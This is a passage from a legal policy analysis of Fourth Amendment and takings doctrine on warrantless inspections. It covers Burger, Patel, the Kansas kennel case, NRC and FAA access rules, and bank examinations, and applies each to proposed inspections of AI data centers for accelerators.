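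It also did not matter that the state wanted to fight crime, or that the inspectors were police officers. A legislature may address a problem with both regulations and criminal law. The officers could examine Burger's stock even though he had no book to compare it with, because otherwise a dishonest dealer could avoid inspection by keeping no records. The same difficulty would arise with a company that had registered none of its accelerators.

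### Brennan's dissent

Justice William Brennan accepted the exception but thought that Burger's business fell outside it. He did not count the inspections themselves as regulation, since they could not be used to justify their own existence. Otherwise, dismantlers had only to register, pay a fee, display a number and keep a book. New York City demanded as much or more of bowling alleys, laundries, locksmiths, sidewalk cafes and coffeehouses. No rule governed how a dismantler ran the yard or what equipment it used, whereas mine owners had to follow elaborate safety standards. Brennan wrote that if a junkyard was closely regulated, few businesses in the city would fall outside the category.

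Brennan also argued that the statute was no substitute for a warrant. It did not guarantee any inspections, limit their number, or guide the police in choosing yards, and the state could not explain why officers had picked Burger's. Brennan was right about this. The majority wrote that owners knew from the statute to expect inspections "on a regular basis", but the text only requires a dismantler to open up when an officer asks, and it has no schedule like the one in the mining law.

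His last argument, which Justice Sandra Day O'Connor did not join, was that the officers were looking for evidence of crime. By admitting that he had no registration and no book, Burger had admitted to breaking every rule in the scheme, so the officers had nothing left to find except stolen goods. They even copied serial numbers from a wheelchair and a walker, which were not vehicle parts. The majority declined to decide whether the inspection covered those two items.

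Brennan noted that Burger could still rely on the state constitution. Five years later, in *People v. Scott* (1992), New York's highest court held that the same junkyard provision violated that constitution. State and city inspectors in New York therefore cannot rely on the federal exception as *Burger* defined it. The ruling does not bind federal inspectors, who would need to satisfy only the Fourth Amendment.

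### How *Patel* narrowed the exception

For almost three decades after *Burger*, lower courts applied the exception generously. Los Angeles then relied on it to defend the hotel ordinance, arguing that hotels were closely regulated and that the ordinary rule therefore did not apply to them. The ordinance failed mainly because it gave hotels no chance of precompliance review.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the city's argument that hotels are closely regulated for two main reasons. It said that each of the four recognized industries posed "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare", while nothing inherent in running a hotel did. It also found few rules that set hotels apart from other businesses. Hotels had to hold a license, collect taxes, post their rates and meet sanitary standards, but every business in Los Angeles needed a license. The few rules specific to hotels, such as changing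 the sheets between guests, did not give owners reason to expect inspectors. Old laws that required inns to take in travelers did not help the city either, because a duty to serve the public is different from a duty to admit officials.

The majority added that the ordinance would have failed the *Burger* test even if hotels had been closely regulated. The majority assumed that the city had a substantial interest in accurate guest registers. But the city had not shown that warrantless inspections were necessary, since the police could get an ex parte warrant or guard the register until a hearing. The ordinance also did not limit which hotels officers chose or how often they came.

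Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Clarence Thomas, replied that the exception depended on whether people entering the business would expect close supervision, and had never depended on danger. A caterer who serves wine, for example, is not running a dangerous business. He listed trades that lower courts had found to be closely regulated, including pharmacies, nursing homes, day-care centers, barbershops and rabbit dealers. He thought the Supreme Court had recognized only four because it chose to hear so few of these cases. He counted more rules for hotels than New York had for junkyards, and at least 41 states had local register laws like the one in Los Angeles.

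His sharpest argument was about necessity. Ex parte warrants had been a possible alternative in all four earlier cases, yet the Court had approved warrantless inspections in each. He argued that if the availability of such warrants now defeats the second condition, the majority had implicitly overruled those cases. Police who wanted to keep their inspections a surprise would have to get a warrant before every visit, because they could not know which of more than 2,000 motels would refuse. He also mocked the majority's reliance on the mining law's schedule, since ten searches a day would satisfy a rule requiring at least four a year.

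The majority did not properly address necessity. It rejected the city's argument that operators might falsify records if inspectors needed a warrant, because that argument could justify warrantless inspections under any record-keeping law. This suggests that a government needs a reason specific to the industry, such as the fact that stolen parts leave a junkyard within days. Lower courts have since had to decide how strong that reason must be.

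### What counts as the industry

The federal appeals courts disagree about how much weight to give an industry's danger after *Patel*. Each court covers a region, called a circuit, and its rulings do not bind the others. As the Tenth Circuit noted in *Johnson v. Smith* (2024), the Fifth, Sixth and Seventh Circuits treat danger as one factor among several, while the Eighth seems to require it.

The Tenth Circuit considers the history of warrantless inspections in the industry, how extensive and intrusive the rules are, whether other jurisdictions have similar rules, and whether the industry would threaten the public if unregulated. It reads the last factor as helping the government in some cases, because a new industry that poses a serious new threat could be closely regulated without such a history, as the Supreme Court had suggested for nuclear power.

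The result can also depend on how broadly a court defines the industry. In *Calzone v. Olson* (2019), a rancher argued that his dump truck, which he used only for his own ranch, was not part of the closely regulated trucking business. The Eighth Circuit disagreed because the truck was subject to many of the same rules and could damage roads or injure other drivers just as easily.

In *Mexican Gulf Fishing* (2023), the Fifth Circuit reviewed a federal regulation that required charter boats, which take paying passengers out to fish, to carry a device that sends their GPS position to the government. A trial court had upheld the regulation on the ground that fishing is closely regulated. The Fifth Circuit reversed, finding that charter fishing was a separate industry from commercial fishing. Federal law treated the two differently, charter boats accounted for a tiny share of all fishing, and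 the danger of overfishing by commercial fleets did not make charter boats closely regulated.

In November 2025 the First Circuit upheld continuous GPS tracking of Maine lobster boats in *Thompson v. Wilson*, and on October 5, 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The ruling is easier to reconcile with the Fifth Circuit's decision than it looks, because the Fifth Circuit had distinguished commercial fishing, which includes lobstering, from charter trips. Both rulings matter for any plan to leave monitoring devices in a data center between visits, because such devices are more like a continuous tracker than like an inspector. A company that only rents out floor space might also use the distinction between commercial and charter fishing to argue that it belongs to a different industry from the AI developers who rent the space.

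### A kennel in Kansas

*Johnson v. Smith* is the most detailed recent application of the test. Scott Johnson trained bird dogs for their owners at the Kansas homestead he shared with his wife, Harlene Hoyt. State law required him to hold a kennel license and allowed inspectors to make routine visits without a warrant. Since 2018 it had also barred inspectors from giving advance notice. The couple sued, and a federal trial court dismissed the case before hearing any evidence.

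The Tenth Circuit revived the Fourth Amendment claim in June 2024. It treated boarding and training kennels as a separate industry from breeders and pet shops, because a trainer's customers own the dogs and will go elsewhere if someone mistreats them. Kansas had detailed rules on housing, feeding, cleaning and exercise, which counted in the state's favor. But Kansas had inspected these kennels for only 33 years, and few other states had similar inspection laws. The court counted 34 states that regulated pet businesses and 20 that regulated boarding or training kennels. Only nine of these allowed unannounced, warrantless inspections other than those for a first license or after a complaint. By comparison, 38 states had laws like New York's in *Burger*.

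The Tenth Circuit also applied the *Burger* test strictly. Kansas needed facts showing that regulating this type of kennel would improve animal welfare, not just a general interest in animal welfare. The Ninth Circuit had required much less in *Killgore v. City of South El Monte* (2021), when it upheld warrantless inspections of massage businesses. It called the fight against prostitution and human trafficking a substantial interest without discussing how regulating massage businesses would help. The Tenth Circuit cited that decision as an example of courts giving the test's first condition only brief attention.

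The Tenth Circuit wanted practical evidence that warrantless inspections were necessary. Kansas argued that kennel owners could hide violations while an inspector went for a warrant. The court answered that owners cannot quickly rebuild an unsound kennel or restore a starved dog to health, and that some violations, such as failing to feed dogs every day, would be hard to prove even with a surprise visit. The government had to show that ex parte warrants would not catch uncooperative owners, or that so many owners refused entry that getting the warrants was impractical. The court cited a Sixth Circuit case about precious-metals dealers, in which the state's chief examiner could recall only one refusal in three years.

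This test is much harder to meet than the one in *Dewey*, where the Supreme Court deferred to a Senate report. A new federal agency would start with no evidence that companies refuse inspections. It could collect some by using warrants for the first year or two, but if nearly every company let its inspectors in, that record would weaken the case for dropping the warrants. Findings by Congress about how easily companies can move or disguise the hardware would therefore be important, and the agency could cite *Dewey* to argue that courts should defer to them.

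Kansas had a stronger case on the third condition, which the court assumed the state had met. Its regulations tied the frequency of inspections to a kennel's record. A kennel that had passed its last three inspections could expect another in 15 to 24 months, and one that had recently failed could expect another in 3 to 12. Inspectors came only on weekdays between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. The court thought these rules limited inspectors' discretion at least as much as the statute in *Burger* had. Owners knew roughly how often to expect a visit but not the day, so the schedule is a useful model for short-notice inspection programs.

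### The 30-minute rule and consent by license

Kansas also charged a $200 fee if nobody made the premises available within 30 minutes of an inspector's arrival. Johnson and Hoyt argued that this violated their constitutional right to travel, because they could not both go more than half an hour from home without risking the fee. The state's regulations let an owner name someone else to meet the inspector, but Johnson had named only his wife because he did not want his helpers dealing with officials on his behalf. The Tenth Circuit upheld the dismissal of this claim. A data center with guards on duty day and night could comply with such a rule far more easily than they could.

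The couple also argued that the state could not make them give up Fourth Amendment rights to stay in business. Under the Kansas statute, accepting a license meant consenting to inspections, and refusing an inspection was grounds for suspending or revoking the license. The state responded only that the inspections did not violate the Fourth Amendment, so when the Tenth Circuit revived the search claim, it had to revive this claim too.

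This kind of consent differs from the reasoning in *Biswell*, where the gun dealer's license mattered because it put the dealer on notice of inspections that were lawful anyway. The Kansas law instead treated the license itself as permission. If that were always enough, a legislature could avoid the *Burger* test by requiring a license for any business it wanted to inspect.

After the case returned to the trial court, Judge Kathryn Vratil of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas held on June 11, 2025, that the warrantless inspection provisions were unconstitutional on their face. She permanently barred the state from making routine surprise inspections of boarding and training kennels without a warrant, and from requiring owners to waive their Fourth Amendment rights to get a license. The lawyer Jerry Hawkins explained in *A new federal ruling may reshape how Kansas conducts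 inspections* that the state may still inspect a kennel before first licensing it, after a complaint, with a warrant, or with the owner's voluntary consent. In Farm Journal's *Warrantless Searches of Private Homesteads by State Officials Ruled Unconstitutional*, the Kansas agriculture department said it was complying with the injunction.

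## Nuclear plants and aviation: access as a condition of a license

A federal judge struck down the provision of the Kansas kennel law that treated a license as permission to enter. Yet the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) have long inspected the companies they license without first getting a warrant. A company needs an NRC license to run a reactor or an FAA certificate to run an airline, and both agencies make access for their inspectors part of the terms. The NRC also stations inspectors permanently at nuclear power plants.

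### How the NRC gets in

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a company needs a license to run a reactor or to possess most radioactive material. The Act's inspection clause, 42 U.S.C. 2201(o), authorizes the NRC to provide for whatever inspections of licensed activities are necessary to carry out the Act. Unlike the mining statute, it sets no minimum number of visits.

The NRC's regulation 10 CFR 50.70, as reproduced in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.50.70 Inspections*, requires a company with a reactor license or construction permit to give inspectors "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular plant employees. The rule covers the resident inspectors assigned to the site and any others whom the NRC's regional office names as likely to visit. Inspectors must first identify themselves and follow the plant's rules on security, radiation and personal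 safety.

The company must also provide an office. A senior NRC official has to approve the space, and the NRC supplies the furniture and communication equipment, according to the version of the rule that CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces federal regulations, checked in February 2026. A more detailed parallel rule for factories that make reactor fuel, in the government's online eCFR, requires the office to be rent-free and for the inspectors' exclusive use, with heat, light and cleaning at the company's expense. Nobody outside should be able to see or hear what happens in it, which presumably helps when a worker wants to report a problem.

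Power reactor operators must also make sure their employees and contractors do not tell anyone at the site that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to. A guard who checks an inspector's badge at the gate must not warn the control room. The rule helps prevent the kind of quick equipment shutdowns that commenters described to OSHA in 1980.

Inspectors with "unfettered" access may still need an escort in some areas. In 1979 the owner of the Point Beach plant in Wisconsin wrote to the NRC after an inspector questioned its access procedures. A legal opinion that the NRC recorded in May 1980 concluded that a plant could require an escort for nonresident inspectors in vital, radiation and contamination areas, but had to give them immediate, unescorted access everywhere else.

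The nuclear wording would work badly in a data center with tenants. An operator's regular employees often cannot open a tenant's cage, so an inspector with equivalent access could walk the aisles of the 1,000-rack site but not enter the cages. A ban on announcing the inspector's arrival would also leave the three tenants no time to object. A data center statute would have to state what access inspectors have to tenants' space and when tenants learn of a visit.

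### What resident inspectors do

A resident inspector is an NRC employee who works full time at one plant. Residents watch operators in the control room, walk through the plant, observe tests and repairs, and read the company's fault reports. They don't run the plant or give its operators orders. When something goes wrong, they are usually the first NRC staff on the scene.

Resident inspectors do much of their work under written procedures, which each set a range for how many samples, such as pieces of equipment or repair jobs, they should check. Their work is part of a baseline program that also includes visits by specialist teams. The program took an estimated 2,165 inspection hours a year at each reactor site when it began in 2000, according to the NRC, and later settled at about 2,000.

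The NRC has since cut its inspections sharply. In 2025 its staff told inspectors to complete the minimum number of samples in each procedure instead of a number in the middle of the range, as the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) explains. On March 25, 2026, the commissioners voted to eliminate five of the resident inspectors' procedures, which had found few performance problems, and to move their most important parts into other procedures. They kept eight with minor changes or none.

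The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* puts the total reduction in baseline hours at 38 percent, including the 2025 changes and proposed cuts to security inspections. Cutting 2,000 hours by that percentage would leave about 1,240 a year, or 24 a week, for the whole site. The NRC attributes the reduction to improved industry performance, better technology and directions from Congress and the president. The commissioners also told staff to prepare regional inspectors for licensing work because the agency's resources are shifting "from oversight to licensing".

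None of this ended the resident inspector program. In a vote published by the NRC, one commissioner strongly supported keeping resident inspectors at the plants, and the NRC's announcement called their role key.

Security inspections changed more fundamentally in April 2026, when the commissioners decided that the NRC would stop leading the mock attacks that test each plant's guards. According to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), the companies will run these drills by 2028 while the NRC observes. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) objected that Congress had required an agency-led program after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The change shows that a regulator can keep its full right of entry while handing much of the testing to the company.

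The access rule may change. On July 1, 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed revising its requirements for almost every stage of a reactor's life. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the changes would apply to existing plants as well as new applicants. In September, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter asking the NRC's chairman whether the agency had studied the combined effect of 27 separate rulemakings on safety and independent oversight.

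### The Radiation Technology case

The main court decision on warrants for NRC inspections involved Radiation Technology, Inc., a much smaller business than a power plant. The company used radioactive cobalt-60 to irradiate industrial products in Rockaway, New Jersey. NRC inspectors arrived unannounced at about 7:30 a.m. on October 27, 1976. They interviewed employees, read records and surveyed the building, then returned five days later to check more. The NRC then alleged nine violations. For example, two workers had carried their film badges, which measure radiation exposure, in wallets in their back pockets.

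The company argued that the inspectors had needed a warrant. The NRC replied that the plant manager had consented. The company said that this employee was not part of its management, and that the surprise appearance of inspectors "flashing their badges" had amounted to a threat of force.

In *US Nuclear Reg. Com'n v. Radiation Tech., Inc.* (1981), Judge Meanor of the federal district court in New Jersey held that the inspection was lawful even without the manager's consent, and he did not decide whether that consent was valid. The violations were short-lived and easy to conceal (a worker can move a badge from a wallet to a shirt in seconds), so notice, or the delay in getting a warrant, could have defeated the purpose of the visit.

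Meanor also found that the NRC's regulations were an adequate substitute for a warrant. They set detailed safety standards, limited inspections of premises to reasonable times, and let a company representative accompany the inspectors. He conceded that NRC inspectors had somewhat more discretion than mine inspectors, but he relied on the passage about nuclear power in *Dewey*, which the Supreme Court had decided seven weeks earlier.

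The NRC's internal appeal board had already reached the same result. According to a brief by NRC staff, the board held that users of radioactive material have no expectation of privacy in their activities with it.

Meanor's decision does not bind other courts, and it predates both *Burger* and *Patel*. The lack of a fixed schedule would be the NRC's weakest point under the *Burger* test today. Still, few industries fit the exception better, because nuclear material is dangerous enough to satisfy even the courts that read *Patel* strictly, and the rules cover nearly everything a licensee does with it. A data center operator has far fewer specialized rules to follow, so an agency could not rely on this reasoning just by copying the NRC's access rule.

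### Airlines, aircraft factories and Boeing

The FAA's powers seem even broader. Under *§ 119.59*, the regulation for airlines and other commercial operators, as reproduced by LegalFix, the agency can inspect or test "at any time or place" to see whether a certificate holder is following the law and the terms of its certificate. The company must also keep at its main base a current list of where each required record is and who is responsible for it, which lets an inspector ask for a particular document instead of searching the building.

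Under CustomsMobile's *§ 135.73*, which covers charter and commuter operators, the operator and every employee must allow inspections, including during flights. Syfert's *14 C.F.R. § 125.45*, which covers certain operators of large airplanes, lets inspectors check whether a company is still eligible to hold its certificate.

The FAA's rules allow inspections "at any time or place" and limit only their purpose. The third *Burger* condition seems to rule out such wording, but there is good reason for it in aviation, because aircraft fly at night and land far from the company's offices. A data center also runs all night, but it stays in one place and its inventory does not change hourly. There would be less reason for a data center inspection law to leave out a restriction to working hours and a list of what inspectors may examine.

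The main statute for factories, 49 U.S.C. 44709, lets the FAA reinspect aircraft, engines and production certificate holders, among other things, at any time (OpenJurist, *49 USC 44709*). Companies need a production certificate to manufacture approved aircraft designs, and FAA regulations require certificate holders to let the agency inspect their facilities and products and to allow inspections at their suppliers.

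The rule about suppliers could be adapted for data center tenants. A supplier may hold no FAA certificate, so the manufacturer has to secure access through its contracts. A law could similarly require a data center operator to write inspection rights into its leases. Each tenant would then itself have agreed to the visits, although a court might still ask how voluntary that agreement was if the government required it.

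The FAA used these powers after a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight on January 5, 2024. It sent more inspectors to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, and to the Kansas plant of Spirit AeroSystems, which made the fuselage. It also refused to let Boeing increase production of the 737 MAX until the company improved its quality control. Before the accident, the FAA's oversight of Boeing had relied heavily on audits and on the company's own checks, which limited the value of the agency's right to enter at any time.

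### What happens after a refusal

Both agencies can get access without force because they can threaten the company's permission to operate. According to the opinion in *Radiation Technology*, the NRC in 1981 could change, suspend or revoke a license. It could also issue a notice of violation, impose civil penalties, take back the radioactive material or ask a court for an order, and willful violations could lead to prosecution. Under section 44709, the FAA may amend, suspend or revoke a certificate if it decides, after a reinspection or other investigation, that safety and the public interest require it.

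The civil penalties in the New Jersey case were small and slow to collect. The statute then allowed at most $5,000 for each violation, a limit Congress has since raised. Radiation Technology answered the charges in writing, had eight days of hearings before an administrative law judge, and appealed within the NRC. The NRC set the total at $4,050 and had to sue when the company didn't pay. Almost five years after the inspection, Meanor ordered the company to pay some of the penalties. He also held that a company in such a lawsuit is entitled to have the court consider the case afresh.

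That procedure gave the company ample opportunity to object before it paid anything, a protection similar to the one *Patel* later required for ordinary businesses. Suspending a license is much faster and costs the company far more. FAA certificate holders can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, and an appeal normally puts the FAA's order on hold unless the agency declares an emergency.

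Regulators may also hesitate to use a sanction this severe, because closing a power plant or grounding an airline hurts customers who did nothing wrong. The limit on Boeing's production was a useful middle course, which cost the company future sales without stopping work at the factory. If a company turned inspectors away, a data center regulator could likewise bar it from installing new accelerators but let it keep running the machines it already has. The regulator would need a statute that gave it this power.

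### Whether a license can be consent

The usual defense of these arrangements is that a company consents to inspection when it accepts a license. The government could bar private companies from running reactors, as it did before 1954, so, the argument goes, it may also license them on terms. An applicant who dislikes the terms can go into another business. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2021) describes the theory behind safety inspections in this way. Even the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid*, which supported landowners against a state access rule, argued that admitting inspectors is frequently a reasonable condition of a license.

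The power to refuse a license does not let the government grant one on any terms it likes. States may refuse to let unqualified people drive, but a state could hardly give licenses only to drivers who let the police search their homes. Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government may not require people to give up a right in exchange for a benefit if it could not take that right directly. In *Frost v. Railroad Commission* (1926), the Supreme Court applied this doctrine to a trucking company that carried goods under private contract. It held that California could not require the company to take on the duties of a public carrier in order to use the highways, even if the state could have kept it off them altogether.

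A business that already exists may also have no real choice, as Justice Stewart objected in *Dewey*. A company that applied for a reactor license in 1960 knew about the inspections before it spent any money, but the owner of an existing data center could refuse them only by giving up the whole investment.

Defenders can answer that the driving example fails because searching a home has nothing to do with driving. In property cases, the Supreme Court has required an "essential nexus" between a permit condition and the reason for requiring the permit, and "rough proportionality" between the condition and the effects of the owner's project. Checking radiation records at a plant that handles cobalt passes both tests easily. For a license meant to stop accelerator smuggling, counting accelerators would also pass, but copying every tenant's stored files would not.

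This is a good answer to the charge of extortion, but it comes from property law. Even if a condition passes both tests, so that the government owes the owner nothing, the resulting search may still be unreasonable under the Fourth Amendment.

Another reply is to drop consent and treat the license, as the Court did in *Biswell*, only as notice of inspections that are lawful on other grounds. Meanor took the same approach when he left the plant manager's consent undecided. This is the better account of nuclear and aviation inspections. On this account, a license, as part of a detailed set of rules, would strengthen the case for inspecting data centers without a warrant but would not be enough by itself.

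### Permanent presence as a taking of property

The NRC's resident inspectors also raise a question under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. An inspector who occupies a room in a company's building is using the company's property, even if the inspection is lawful.

In the leading case, *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held six to three that a California regulation took growers' property. The regulation let union organizers enter growers' land for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, to talk to workers. The nursery, a strawberry farm, alleged that organizers arrived without notice at five o'clock one morning in October 2015 and called to workers through bullhorns.

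Courts usually decide whether a limit on land use is a taking by weighing several factors, such as its economic impact. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that this test doesn't apply when the government gives itself or someone else a right to enter. Such a right is automatically a taking, even if it covers only part of the day, and a shorter right of access only reduces the compensation.

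Read alone, the rule would make the government pay for almost every inspection program. The majority gave three reasons why it would not:

- An isolated entry, without any continuing right of access, is at most a trespass.
- Owners never had a right to keep out officials making a reasonable search, so a search that complies with the Fourth Amendment and state law takes nothing from them.
- The government may require access in return for a benefit "such as a permit, license, or registration", if the condition passes the tests of nexus and proportionality.

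The majority said that, under the last of these, health and safety inspections will generally not be takings. It cited inspection laws for pesticides, hydroelectric projects and pharmaceuticals, along with the NRC's power under section 2201(o).

Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought California had only regulated the growers' right to exclude people, and that a temporary right of entry should count as a taking only if it went too far. He doubted that the exceptions would protect ordinary inspections. His examples ranged from food inspections to checks on preschools, according to a blog from Lewis & Clark Law School. Legal Planet's *Supreme Court Finds California Labor Access Regulation Works Unconstitutional Taking* (2021) agreed with him and predicted that property owners would bring takings claims against environmental and public health programs. That worry seems overstated for short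 visits, because any inspection that satisfies the Fourth Amendment should normally fall within the exception for reasonable searches.

An inspector's permanent office is a harder case, and Breyer's approach does not help the government much. He distinguished temporary access from permanent occupation, which the Court had treated as an automatic taking in *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982). That case concerned a New York law requiring landlords to let cable companies install equipment on their buildings. A room that the government keeps indefinitely for its own use would be more like the cable equipment than like a visit. So would the seals and cameras that some researchers want to leave in data centers between inspections.

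The exception for licenses probably covers the NRC's resident inspectors and their rent-free offices. Cedar Point did not discuss either, but providing a room at a nuclear plant is a modest condition compared with the danger of an accident.

### Resident inspectors without a license

Data centers need no federal license to operate, so the government cannot offer one in exchange for an on-site office. The majority's mention of registration does not change this. Registering a pesticide allows its maker to sell it, but a compute registry that only records who owns accelerators gives a company nothing new.

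Congress could make registration a condition of running a large site. Operators would then rely on *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which raisin growers challenged a program that required them to set aside part of their crop for the government. The Court held that the program was a taking and rejected the argument that growers had accepted it by choosing to sell raisins. In *Cedar Point* the majority cited *Horne* for the principle that "basic and familiar uses of property" are not special benefits that the government can withhold until an owner gives up a constitutional right.

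An operator would say that running its own computers in its own building is such a use. The government would compare the largest AI data centers to pesticide plants, where the danger to the public justifies the permit. Requiring a license for every office server room would look like the raisin program, so the government's argument would be much stronger if Congress limited the requirement to very large sites and explained what harm they could cause.

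If the exception failed, the government could still pay companies for the space. The Fifth Amendment allows takings but requires compensation. If an inspector's office took up 250 square feet and fair rent were $50 per square foot a year, the office would cost $12,500 a year, or $1.5 million a year for all 120 sites in the hypothetical registry. Companies would probably ask for more to cover security and disruption, but the property claim alone would not make a resident program unaffordable.

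But payment would not resolve a Fourth Amendment problem. An administrative warrant allows a defined visit, and it would be hard to write one for an inspector who stays for years. Without the operator's agreement, a resident program would almost certainly depend on the exception for closely regulated industries. The First Circuit's decision on tracking lobster boats offers some support because it upheld continuous monitoring, but a device that reports a boat's position reveals much less than an inspector could see in a server hall.

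Resident inspectors would also take more staff than the registry needs. Under the inspection plan for the 120 sites, two inspectors would make 40 two-day visits a year, or 160 working days on site, which is less than one full-time job. Posting two residents at each of the 20 largest sites would take 40 people. Residents could see machines arrive and leave, and operators could not prepare a hall before inspectors arrived. But a stock of accelerators changes slowly, and surprise counts would catch most large discrepancies. Residents would make more sense if the law also regulated how companies secure their models or what they may train, because those can change daily.

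A voluntary arrangement would avoid most of these difficulties. The Commerce Department could, for instance, make access for inspectors a condition of its advance approval to receive exported chips. The condition would be fairly easy to defend if inspectors only checked the chips, because the approval is a valuable benefit that a company can decline and still operate. The condition would not apply to a company in the United States that buys its chips domestically and never seeks the approval.

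## Bank examiners and their reach into cloud data centers

Federal bank examiners can see almost anything inside a bank, whether or not they suspect it has broken a rule. Like the nuclear regulator, they supervise companies that need the government's permission to operate, and they keep staff permanently at the largest ones. They also have access to outside firms that process a bank's data, and used that access in 2019 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business.

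### The state as visitor

An OSHA inspector checks whether a workplace follows a set of rules. A bank examiner also checks compliance, but mainly wants to know whether the bank is likely to stay solvent, and may criticize it for holding many risky loans even if every one of them is legal.

This power, which lawyers call visitorial power, is older than modern regulation. In English law, the founder of a college or hospital had a right to "visit" it, which meant looking into its affairs and correcting what was wrong. The government had a similar right over the corporations it chartered, because it had created them. When Congress set up the national banking system in the 1860s, it largely kept the states from exercising visitorial power over national banks.

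The U.S. Supreme Court considered the limits of that power in *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009). In 2005, Eliot Spitzer, New York's attorney general, wrote to several national banks asking for unpublished information about their lending, to see whether they had broken the state's fair-lending law. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that charters national banks, and a bankers' association both sued to stop him. The Court held that the attorney general could not issue his own subpoenas to the banks but could sue them.

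Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion distinguished a government that supervises a corporation from one that enforces the law against it. A supervisor can look through the books at any time and for any reason. An attorney general who sues must allege a violation, survive a motion to dismiss, and get documents under rules that a judge enforces. Four justices agreed that the subpoenas were barred but would have barred the lawsuits too, deferring to the OCC's view that lawsuits were a form of visitation.

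A compute registry almost certainly couldn't claim visitorial power over data center operators just because they are corporations. Barlow's was a corporation, and the Court still required OSHA to get a warrant. Most American data center companies are also chartered by a state, often Delaware, so the federal government cannot claim to be their founder.

### How bank examinations work

Under 12 U.S.C. 481, OCC examiners may thoroughly examine all of a national bank's affairs, as often as the OCC thinks necessary, and may question its officers under oath. 12 U.S.C. 1820(d) requires every bank with federal deposit insurance to have a full on-site examination at least every 12 months, or every 18 months if it is small and in good condition. In 2018 Congress raised the size limit for the longer interval to $3 billion in assets.

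Some weeks before an examination, the agency usually sends the bank a list of the documents it wants. Examiners then read a sample of loan files, check whether the bank has graded its loans honestly, interview managers and report to the board. They rate the bank from 1 to 5, where 5 is the worst.

The rating and the report are confidential, and even the bank may not publish them, although formal enforcement orders are normally public. Confidentiality reduces the risk that a poor rating will set off a run on the bank, and it makes managers more willing to talk to examiners. Since 2006, a bank has also been able to show its regulator a lawyer's confidential advice without losing the right to withhold that advice from everyone else.

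Each of the biggest banks has its own team of examiners, who work there or nearby all year, attend meetings, read internal risk reports and carry out a series of narrower reviews. Anthropic admits outside evaluators and has compared them to examiners of this kind. The arrangement gives the agency a lot of information, but examiners can still miss what matters. In 2012 the OCC had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase when the bank lost more than $6 billion on derivatives trades run from London. Senate investigators later found that the bank had omitted information it should have given the OCC, and that examiners had failed to follow up reports showing that the traders had broken their risk limits.

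### Securities examinations

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has a narrower power. Brokers and investment advisers must keep certain records, and two statutes (15 U.S.C. 78q and 80b-4) subject those records to "reasonable periodic, special, or other examinations" at any time. Congress set no general minimum frequency for these examinations, as it did for banks. In recent years the SEC has examined roughly 10 to 17 percent of its registered advisers annually, so some go many years without an examination. FINRA, an industry-funded body that the SEC oversees, does much of the routine examination of brokers.

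SEC examiners mostly check whether firms follow the rules that protect investors, and they can refer what they find to the agency's enforcement lawyers. Their work is therefore closer to an ordinary regulatory inspection than a bank examiner's work is.

The SEC can also reach brokers' records in a data center. If a broker stores its required records with an outside company, SEC rule 17a-4 requires that company to sign an undertaking about access. Since 2022, a cloud provider can sign a narrower undertaking, promising only to help and not impede the SEC's access, as long as the broker can retrieve the records itself. An examiner can then copy the files from the broker's office without entering the data center.

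### Following the bank's work to its suppliers

In 1962, when small banks were starting to share computers, Congress passed what is now the Bank Service Company Act to make sure that examiners could still inspect a bank's bookkeeping if the bank paid someone else to do it.

The key provision, 12 U.S.C. 1867(c), applies when a bank hires anyone to perform a covered service. The bank's regulator may then examine that service as though the bank were performing it on its own premises, as PolicyRisk's *Title 12, §1867* explains. The bank must notify the regulator of the arrangement within 30 days of signing the contract or of the service starting, whichever comes first. The provision applies even if the supplier does not own a bank, belong to one or hold a license.

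The covered services include sorting checks, calculating interest, preparing statements, and other "clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical, or similar functions". A company that runs a bank's account software clearly provides covered services. A company that only rents out computing power could more plausibly argue that it does not, but regulators treat cloud services as covered, and no court appears to have ruled against them.

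The Act gives the agencies much less leverage over a supplier than over a bank. They may issue the rules and orders they need to carry out the Act, but they cannot revoke a cloud company's charter. Their strongest threat is usually to tell a bank that using a supplier that refuses examination is unsafe.

### The 2019 visit to Amazon

In April 2019, examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond visited an Amazon facility in Virginia. Most of what is publicly known about the visit comes from people who spoke to *The Wall Street Journal*. The examiners focused on the company's resilience and backup systems and described the visit as the first in their ongoing oversight, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Regulators Inspected Amazon Cloud Unit When Capital One Breach Was Underway* (2019). An Amazon employee chaperoned them. They could read certain documents on Amazon's laptops but not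 take anything away, according to The Daily Beast's *Federal Reserve Examined Amazon Facility in Virginia*.

Afterwards the Fed asked for more documents. According to the trade publication Banking Dive, Amazon pushed back and demanded to know how the Fed would store and use its data, who would have access, and for how long. Technology companies had generally resisted this kind of oversight by arguing that they only sell the system and customers are responsible for running and securing it.

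Amazon's questions were reasonable, since documents about its backup systems could help someone attack thousands of customers outside banking. But a bank could hardly make its examiners read everything on the bank's own laptops and leave without any documents. If the Act lets examiners treat the service as if it were on the bank's premises, Amazon seems to have given them less than they were entitled to.

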